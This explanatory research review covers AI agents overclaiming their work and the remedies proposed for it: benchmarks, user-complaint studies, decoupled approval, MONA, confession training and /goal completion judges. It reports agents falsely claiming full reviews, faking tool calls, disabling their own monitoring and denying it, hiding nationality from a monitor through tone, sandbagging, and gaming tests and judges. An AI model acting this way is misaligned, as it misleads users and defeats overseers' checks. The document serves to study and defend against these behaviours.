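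Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), and 622 of those 774 runs (80.4%) were misleading. A user who picked one of the 1,140 reports at random would therefore have had a 55% chance of getting a misleading one. The percentages below are shares of the incomplete runs, for six of the models and for all twelve together:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading in total |
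|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% | 80.4% |

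The ranking depends on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit overclaims, but most of its reports didn't mention the gap. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a full review.

In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and wrote that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions tend to rely on a vague verb. In the planning job, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" after opening 24 of the 519 files in them. The sentence is true if looking up a packet in an index counts as evaluating it, so the agent has loosened the standard of success without saying anything false. By contrast, Opus 5 plainly admitted what it had not read in one proof review. It reported reading 74 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

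The 80.4% total for misleading reports is more reliable than its split between overclaims and omissions. The judge's repeated verdicts differed in 69 runs, and in 43 of those they switched between overclaim and omission, which both count as misleading. The omissions are the easiest to dispute, but the prompt had asked about scope, so an agent that didn't mention the files it hadn't opened also failed to answer a question.

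These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse.

### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed to have checked everything missed 58.2% of the planted defects. Agents that didn't mention that their check was incomplete missed 42.0%, and agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. The false claim doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the necessary lines and 1.8% when any were missing. But a user who reads that the agent checked everything has no reason to expect the higher miss rate.

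Agents that admitted their review was incomplete had the highest miss rate, at 76.8%. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Users of these agents at least knew that someone still had to check the rest.

An agent can open a file without checking it. In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, though the faulty step was the only one that didn't. OverclaimBench would count that file as opened, so its figures leave out overclaims of this kind.

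### Handing the reading to subagents

An obvious remedy for a long reading list is to divide it among subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
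| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

With subagents, more of the reviews were complete, so users got fewer misleading reports overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent almost never admitted it. The share of incomplete reviews that agents reported misleadingly rose, mostly because of the Claude models, which went from 65% to 88%. The GPT models were already at about 95% without subagents.

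One possible reason is that the main agent has only its subagents' reports to work from. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the reviews left incomplete with subagents are a different sample from those left incomplete without them.

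### Complaints from real users

People run into the same problem in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. GPT-5.4 found and classified episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and human experts accepted 93% of a sample as genuine.

Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes. Only breaking an explicit rule (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. Problems became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

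The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many sessions contained a false report. The count also leaves out every false report that a developer believed, because the developer had no reason to object.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues examined claims from this material that the agent had corrected or admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. They could classify 339 of these claims, of which 235 (69.3%) overstated the task's success. The others misdescribed the agent's observations, gave a faulty technical explanation, or misattributed work.

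The agent had often done real work before it overstated the result. One agent combined two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded it to the wrong copy of the project, so the request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Both agents treated an easier result as proof of the one the user had asked for.

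Correcting such a claim typically took three more messages from the user and between five and six minutes of recorded agent activity.

The 69.3% doesn't measure how often agents make false reports, because the sample contains only false or unsupported claims. It may also misrepresent the mix of such claims if users catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose agents make 300 false claims of success and 300 false technical explanations. If users catch 60% of the false successes, because something visibly doesn't work, but only 10% of the false explanations, a sample of caught claims would contain 180 false successes and 30 false explanations. False success would then look six times as common. The sample also leaves out claims that the agent kept defending, because it includes only those the agent conceded were wrong.

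Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This is better evidence of how common the problem is, but they don't offer it as an estimate for all reports. Sampling one report per session underrepresents reports from long sessions, some claims couldn't be checked, and the developers had chosen to publish their logs. The figure also isn't comparable with OverclaimBench's, because it covers any kind of false claim about the work and includes reports on short, easy tasks.

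### Agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other agents, and compared the coding agents' final reports with the logs of what they had done. The logs contradicted six of the 42 reports on agents built from scratch and three of the 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent.

In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 said that its research agent was complete and that all its citations worked. One round earlier, a judge had given the agent 5 points out of 100 on both practice cases and told Qwen3.6 that there were no matching citations. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program, although it had never run the version it delivered.

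The contradiction rate is much lower than in OverclaimBench, partly because Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it. An agent that truthfully described its tests passed this audit even if its product failed every hidden test. Such failures were common, and the agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on the hidden tests.

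In a third set of tasks, coding agents added features to existing agents, and 33 attempts produced a finished agent. Thirteen of those agents showed the same problem, reporting results that their own records contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once when it hadn't applied it at all.

### Training that rewards looking finished

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader can't easily tell whether the agent has done a difficult part of the job, the agent can score well by skipping that part and making the rest look good. Greenblatt calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking* and suspects it is a collection of learned habits and rationalizations rather than a deliberate plan to deceive.

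This account draws mostly on Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. In one job, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a style of code that allows interruptions. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The agent then presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice to keep the old versions available. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

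These are one heavy user's impressions, and Greenblatt says that running agents for long periods on very hard tasks probably makes the problem more common and more visible. Some of the failures may also reflect limited ability. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced on comparably hard tasks within a year. Five months later, OverclaimBench found similar behavior in newer models, though on different tasks.

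Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model also made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts during training. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came after that change, but still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. This doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, because a model can learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done.

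Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training could produce overclaims without ever rewarding a false report. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, claiming to have finished would have earned the same reward as finishing. The model could have learned the claim as its goal, and nobody would have noticed until it faced a job long enough that it reported finishing before it had. A stricter grader would not help, because there would be no false reports to catch during training. Developers would need longer and more tedious training tasks.

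### Losing track, or choosing what to read

An agent may lose track of what it has read. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often reported its work as complete shortly before it ran out of room for more text. Subagents make it harder to keep track, because the main agent doesn't see everything they read or skip.

Forgetting can't explain why an agent that opened one proof file reported reading 240. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation in the security audit, where all 100 files would fill only 3.5% of the smallest commercial model's context window. Across OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

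A forgetful agent should make mistakes in both directions, sometimes reporting less than it did. In the reports that Wang and colleagues checked, all nine contradictions were in the 40 reports that claimed completion, and none were in the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. If both kinds of report were equally prone to error, this would happen by chance about once in 60 times. But an admission of failure is harder to contradict than a claim of success, so the pattern is only suggestive.

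Another possibility is that the agents made a sensible choice. A competent reviewer doesn't read every line of every file, and a request for a one-page brief may suggest that the user doesn't want an exhaustive review. In one release check, Opus 5 read about 100 files it considered risky and searched the other 120 or so for specific problems. It told the user it had done this, and the judge labeled the report an admission.

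The subagent experiment supports this explanation for some of the unopened files. Opus 5 had never used subagents in the main tests, so forbidding them should have made no difference. But the instruction that forbade them also included the words "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself", and with it Opus 5 left files unopened in 28 runs out of 100, down from 61. Smyth and colleagues didn't design the experiment for this comparison, but the drop suggests that the model was able to do the reading and often didn't treat it as necessary. It still claimed a full review in 21 of the 28 incomplete runs.

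Selective reading may therefore explain many of the unopened files and perhaps some of the omissions, but it doesn't explain the 409 runs in which the agent said it had read everything. Training that rewards agents for appearing to have finished is the best available explanation for most of those runs, but the evidence for it is indirect, and Smyth and colleagues did not test it.

### Telling the explanations apart

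A simple test for forgetting would be to show the agent, just before it writes its report, an automatically generated list of the files it has opened. The overclaims should largely disappear if forgetting caused them, and continue if it didn't.

Researchers could also ask the agent afterward which files it skipped. Greenblatt found that an agent asked whether it had followed the full instructions would typically answer immediately that it hadn't. This suggests the agent had the information when it wrote its report. But the question may hint that something is missing, so researchers should also ask agents that did finish. If those agents also say they didn't, the answer is weak evidence that an agent skipped work.

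One test for selective reading is to tell some agents that a partial review is fine as long as the report lists what they skipped. An agent that had been sampling in good faith would have no reason to hide it. If many agents still falsely claimed to have read everything, a misunderstanding about the job could not explain it.

Testing the training explanation would take a more expensive experiment. Developers would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with a grader that sees only the final report and one with a grader that also sees the tool records. They would then compare how often each copy overclaims on new reviews. If the copy graded only on its reports overclaims more, that would be direct evidence that rewarding convincing reports causes overclaiming.

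All of these tests depend on records that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face incident, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls by agents that expected the scorer to inspect them.

Agents also have to judge what their instructions permit. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

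## Training methods that separate the judge from the actor

Training can teach an agent to overclaim if a persuasive report raises its reward. A better judge would help, but developers can also change which behavior a score reinforces, so that an action cannot affect the feedback used to evaluate it. This is called *decoupling*. Current-reward optimization has a similar aim but changes how an agent plans. Decoupling changes how the agent is trained, so it also suits neural networks with no explicit planning step.

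### Taking one action and asking about another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a safe but impractical procedure. The agent describes an action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent carries it out. Even an action that would corrupt the supervisor's scores therefore gets an uncorrupted score. The procedure is impractical because the agent has to wait for a person before every step.

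Decoupled approval gets a similar result without the wait. The supervisor's score, called *approval*, takes an action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to look for the action with the highest approval at each step. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy π: an action a to take, and an action k to ask about.
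3. It takes a, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. It receives a score d for k, including any corruption.
5. Training uses d to adjust the probability of k. It does not reinforce a.

The update rule is

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s),

where θ is the agent's adjustable settings, α is the step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change the settings to make k more likely. If k were always the same action as a, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning with approval as the reward.

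Now suppose that the corruption adds the same amount c to every answer, whatever the question. If δ(s, k) is the true approval, the agent receives d = δ(s, k) + c. Leaving out the step size, the average update is

average of [δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s)).

The second term is a product of two averages because c depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. The second of these, the average of ∇ log π(k | s), is always zero. It equals the sum of π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) over all actions, which is the sum of ∇π(k | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The average update is therefore the same as if nobody had tampered. In ordinary learning, c depends on the same action that training reinforces, so the term does not split into two averages and the corruption remains.

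Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to every score. Under ordinary learning, the agent scores 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press.

If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, the button adds an average of 5 points to the answers about both actions. Answers about working average 6 and answers about pressing average 5, so the agent learns to work. If it presses with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so working scores 1 point higher for any p.

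Individual scores are still noisy. When the agent presses half the time, a question about working receives a score of either 1 or 11, and a question about pressing receives either 0 or 10. The agent may need many questions to detect the one-point difference, so tampering can slow learning even though it no longer misdirects the agent.

### An indirect link between the question and the action

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. On a task with the same three numbers, drawing the two actions separately was not enough. The agent's estimates favored the desired action on more than 80% of steps in only 15 of 100 runs.

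The problem is that the agent's policy affects both draws and changes during training. Suppose training has two equally long phases. In the first, the agent has a 90% chance of pressing the button and a 90% chance of asking about pressing it. In the second, both chances are 10%.

| | Average score in phase 1 | Average score in phase 2 | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about working | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
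| Questions about pressing | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Working scores one point higher than pressing in each phase, but pressing scores far higher overall because most of the questions about it come from the first phase, when frequent pressing inflated every score.

The remedy is to give more weight to answers to questions the agent rarely asks. Both phases then count equally for each action, and the averages return to 6 and 5. With this correction, 98% of runs met the 80% standard. The update rule for θ doesn't need the correction, and 95% of its runs met the standard. When the agent asked about the action it was taking, no runs of either algorithm met the standard.

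### Scores stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically interfere with its feedback. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents the agent's score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, because the program then puts that block back in position, but moving the other corrupts every later score.

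Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the score shown by the blocks ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

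| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients (the update rule for θ), approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
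| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Much of the reduction in tampering came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval. With Q-learning, that change reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further to 12%. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions didn't seek out the blocks, but it tampered with them if it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling therefore matters most when an agent's normal work gives it chances to tamper with its feedback, as when a coding agent can edit the tests that score it.

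The tampering detector shows why a penalty alone may fail. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over two training runs per method, and the tampering rates for the approval methods differed by less than three points between runs. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the supervisor was unusually well informed. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far too many for people to provide the feedback.

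### When corruption depends on the question

The proof fails if an action raises the scores only for questions about that action. Suppose the button adds 10 points to questions about pressing and nothing to questions about working. If the agent presses with probability p, questions about pressing score 10p on average, while questions about working score 1. The agent therefore learns to press if p starts above 10% and to work if p starts below it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval often avoids tampering because agents seldom choose tampering actions at first, but they did not prove it.

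Persuasion can work like this second button. If the file-reviewing agent convinces its supervisor that seeing a filename counts as reviewing the file, approval rises for listing files but not for reading them. Decoupling doesn't cancel out this difference, so it gives little protection against an agent that argues for a looser standard of success. It also can't help if tampering replaces every score with the same number, because the scores then contain no information about which action is better.

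The proof also assumes the supervisor's approval is accurate. A supervisor who does not realize a skipped file matters will approve of skipping it, and decoupled approval will teach the agent to skip it. Asking about actions the agent did not take makes the supervisor's job harder, since there is no result to look at. People may find it easier to judge larger actions, such as where a robot should go, than individual motor commands. But a single large action can set off a long series of small ones, some of which may tamper with the feedback.

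### Rewarding each step by itself

MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", also relies on a supervisor's foresight, but the supervisor judges the action that the agent takes. The method targets plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later on. An ordinary agent chooses its action to maximize the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step and γ makes later rewards count for less. A MONA agent maximizes only

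immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later. The rewards that actually arrive later don't reinforce the earlier action, so the agent gains nothing by preparing to exploit them.

One experiment in *MONA* gave a language model partial control over its own judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. An LLM judge scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the program's reward also reinforced the tests, and the model learned to write the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse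 on tests that neither model had written.

The MONA model received the same scores but wrote a program that sorted the list. Writing easy tests gave it no advantage, because the reward for the program no longer counted toward the step in which the model wrote the tests. It could still have cheated in the second step by writing a program that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected outputs.

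The setup was somewhat artificial. The model could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The reward also included a penalty for long programs, which favored returning the list unchanged over sorting it.

In a second experiment, Gemini summarized invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. A decision earned +1 if it matched the training data and −1 if it did not. An applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.4 per decision (0.7 − 0.3).

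The ordinary model scored higher than that. It had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, then to use the summary's tone when deciding. A monitor that penalized references to nationality found almost none. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The monitor seems to have made little difference to the ordinary model's behavior. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded references to nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. It had probably avoided mentioning nationality even before any training against the monitor.

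The third experiment used a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can get more reward by first blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original experiment's released data that the agent had a hacking rate of 91.5% after ordinary training. With MONA the rate was zero, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

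MONA also eliminated camera blocking in an agent that did it every time at the start of training. Because that agent had already learned the behavior, the method must have done more than prevent the agent from discovering it.

### Keeping results out of the approval

Under MONA, the agent can still influence the approval of its current action, for example by misleading the person who rates it. Using results to improve the ratings can also bring back the original problem. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a second, unchanging model and based the approval on that model's decision. Gemini again learned to hint at nationality through tone, because the hints helped the second model decide "correctly". Gemini's later reward no longer mattered, but the approval now depended on a result that Gemini could influence.

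Even a forecast can have this problem if it predicts reward. *MONA* gives the example of a prediction market on how well a loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without pointing out that the model is cheating. The supervisor would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to score well.

The safest approval comes from a supervisor who can see why an action would help, but this limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that experts first took for a mistake. A supervisor would probably have rejected that move, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. *MONA* therefore did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, when people could usually still detect and fix reward hacking.

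The agent can still do better than its supervisor. *MONA* proves that if approval equals the total reward an expert would go on to collect after each action, a perfectly optimized agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can compare all the available actions at each step and may find a better one than the expert would have chosen.

Those experiments didn't show how well MONA works when the approval in the grid comes from a learned judge. Heath tried this by training one model to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, then using the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

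Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned judge was safe, because the agent had little opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses.

### A separate reward for confessing

Decoupled approval and MONA change how training reinforces an agent's work, while confession training adds a report about the work and scores it separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a *confession* on request after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and describes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score does not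 affect the main answer's score, or vice versa.

Suppose the file-reviewing agent earns a reward of 0.9 for a brief that makes its review look complete. If a single score covered both the brief and any confession, confessing that it left files unread might lower the score to 0.5. With separate scores, the agent keeps the 0.9 and earns an additional reward for an honest confession. Training then doesn't penalize the confession, though it still rewards the misleading brief.

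OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as breaking instructions or exploiting a grader. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure appears to be a share of all responses, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke them in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

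According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it also makes confessions less useful when an agent has lost track of which files it read.

#### Training against a weak judge

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at detecting bad answers during training, but the model's confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

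In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing how easily a model can earn each reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of success, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. A false denial may also fool the honesty judge half the time, but a model that used a trick can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

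By the same argument, the reward favors dishonesty when the misbehavior is subtle. If a judge accepts a false denial 98% of the time but understands a complicated admission only 90% of the time, the denial gets more reward on average. The letter experiment was an easy case because the judge only had to check one sentence that the model had already identified. It doesn't show what would happen with a long review or a disputed definition of "relevant".

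The honesty judge also works without information on whether the model followed its instructions. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage, because developers can add confessions to all their training tasks instead of a few special tests. But in the earlier math experiments, a judge without known answers eventually rewarded empty assurances. OpenAI used relatively little computation for confession training, and the honesty judge may also become less reliable when models train against it for longer.

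#### What a confession can leave out

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely, when it had misbehaved, to identify the instruction it had broken instead of just saying it was unsure. Its confessions changed little when it had behaved well.

A confession can still miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In the fixed format, the model compares its answer with a list of instructions that it writes itself. It could leave out an instruction that it broke, much as the file-reviewing program left unread files out of its scope. The honesty judge is supposed to penalize missing items, but it can only penalize the ones it detects.

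Confession training also changes the settings that produce the main answer, so it could affect how well the model does its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by giving the honest reporter a separate set of added settings, which are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter cannot change that answer. The reporter's honesty still depends on the judge that trains it.

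### Benefits that come after training

A model's grades of its own work may still have consequences after training ends. Africa and Ting mention that, besides deployment decisions, people's trust and the choice of future training data could give a model reason to inflate grades that never count as reward. The model would have to care about those consequences and expect its grades to influence them. Africa and Ting's experiments did not test for either condition.

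An incentive of this kind can also lead a model to make itself look worse. One of Barak and colleagues' tests included a rule that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Some models deliberately give wrong answers in such tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This was the test where confessions appeared to get worse after training. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these confessions borderline, but a developer deciding whether to trust the score would need to know why the model gave wrong answers.

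Inflated grades can also spread through training data even if the model has no incentive to inflate them. Suppose developers keep only the outputs that a model graded at least 0.8, and train its successor on both the outputs and the grades. Outputs with inflated grades are more likely to pass the filter, so inflation is more common in the successor's training data. Selecting data by the grade therefore has an effect similar to using the grade as a reward. To avoid this, developers would have to select the data using a score that didn't come from the model.

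Confessions have the same problem, because they are useful only if people act on them. If admissions lead developers to retrain a model or cancel its release, confessing has a downside for the model even though the training reward never penalized it. Developers could test for this by giving copies of a model the same tasks but telling some that their confessions will affect deployment and others that they won't. If the first group admitted less of the same misbehavior, the expected consequences would be influencing its confessions.

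## Independent checks on agents at work

Only the companies that train models can use decoupled approval, MONA or confession training. Someone who gives a trained agent a job can still choose who checks the work and what the checker sees. In May 2026 Anthropic added a command for this, /goal, to Claude Code, its program for running Claude as a coding agent. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and Claude starts working. Claude ordinarily stops when it judges the work done, but under /goal a second model decides whether it can stop.

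### How the second model decides

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude would normally return control to the user. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn. On Anthropic's own service, this is Claude Haiku unless the user changes it. The small model gives a short reason and one of three verdicts:

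- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** Claude Code ends the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** Claude Code ends the goal and records it as failed.

In May, VentureBeat described only two verdicts, done and not done. With just those two, an agent facing an impossible condition could end the loop only by persuading the judge that the condition had been met, unless the user stepped in.

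The small model can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what Claude has brought into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate. Tests work well because Claude runs them and the results appear in the conversation. Anthropic also suggests stating what must not change, such as other test files, which matters because an agent can make a test pass by editing it. Even a limit of 20 turns relies on Claude to report its progress against the limit, and the small model judges from that report.

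The loop ends the first time the judge returns "met", so a wrong acceptance ends the job, while a wrong rejection only adds another turn. Suppose a job stays unfinished and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it after each turn. Over ten turns, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real verdicts on the same job are not independent, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because Claude learns from each rejection what the judge found missing, which helps it finish the job but also helps it make unfinished work look finished.

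### Defaults in other tools

OpenAI added a /goal command to its coding agent, Codex, at the end of April, as the software blogger Willison noted in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026). Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two companies had reached "entirely different conclusions about who gets to declare 'done.'"

In Codex, the agent doing the work also declares the goal complete. The user's goal text serves as both the instructions and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, and Codex decides whether it has met them. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex will stop when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". GitHub user patleeman (2026) read the program's source code and found, in *Codex /goal Implementation*, that the model can mark a goal complete but cannot pause or resume it. Vaughan (2026) described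 the same arrangement in July in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, with the agent checking its own completion condition after each turn.

VentureBeat reported in May that developers using LangGraph or Google's Agent Development Kit had to build an independent judge themselves if they wanted one. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, now offers a ready-made one in a test version. According to LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, this grader runs only if the caller supplies a list of criteria. Developers can give it tools to run tests or read files, but it has none by default. The agent stops after three rounds by default, even if the grader hasn't approved the work.

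Google still leaves the design to the developer. In an example from Google's *Loop agents*, a critic comments on a document and a second agent revises it. The reviser also ends the loop when it interprets the critic's comments to mean that the document is finished, so the agent being checked makes the final decision.

The open-source project OpenHands has its own version, in which a second model, the judge, checks for evidence such as test results before the agent can stop. But the sample program in OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop* uses the same model for both agent and judge.

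| Tool | Who declares the job done | What the judge can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code /goal | A separate small model | The conversation |
| Codex /goal | The working agent | Anything the agent can reach |
| LangChain's grader, once switched on | A separate model | The transcript, and more if it has tools |
| Google's example | The revising agent | The critic's comments |
| OpenHands /goal | A separate call to a model, possibly the same one | The transcript |

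Codex's judge has the worst conflict of interest in the table but the best access to evidence, so comparing such checks means looking at both independence and access.

### Four questions about any check

1. Who decides?
2. What evidence does the judge see?
3. Who can shape that evidence?
4. Does the verdict feed back into the actor's training?

In Claude Code's /goal, a separate model decides whether the goal has been met. It reads the conversation, which includes the results of Claude's commands as well as Claude's claims. By default, this model comes from the same family as the one doing the work, and some judge models favor output from models in their own family.

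Claude can shape nearly all of that evidence, because it chooses which files to open, which tests to run and how much of the output to display. Test results are harder to fake than a claim, but an agent could run 12 easy tests out of 300, or run a command that just prints "300 tests passed". The judge can object if it notices, but it can't rerun anything. A fresh judge that reads only the actor's transcript is therefore independent on the first question but not on the third.

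On the fourth question, Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe any training on these verdicts. They affect only what Claude does next in the session. They would also affect a new model if a developer trained it on the sessions marked "achieved".

Users can improve the third answer without replacing the judge. Claude Code also supports a *Stop hook*, a check from the user's settings file that runs whenever Claude finishes a turn. The hook can be an ordinary script, so the user could have it run all 300 tests and compare the test files with a saved copy. As long as Claude can't edit the script or the saved copy, it no longer chooses what the judge receives.

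### A judge inside a self-improving system

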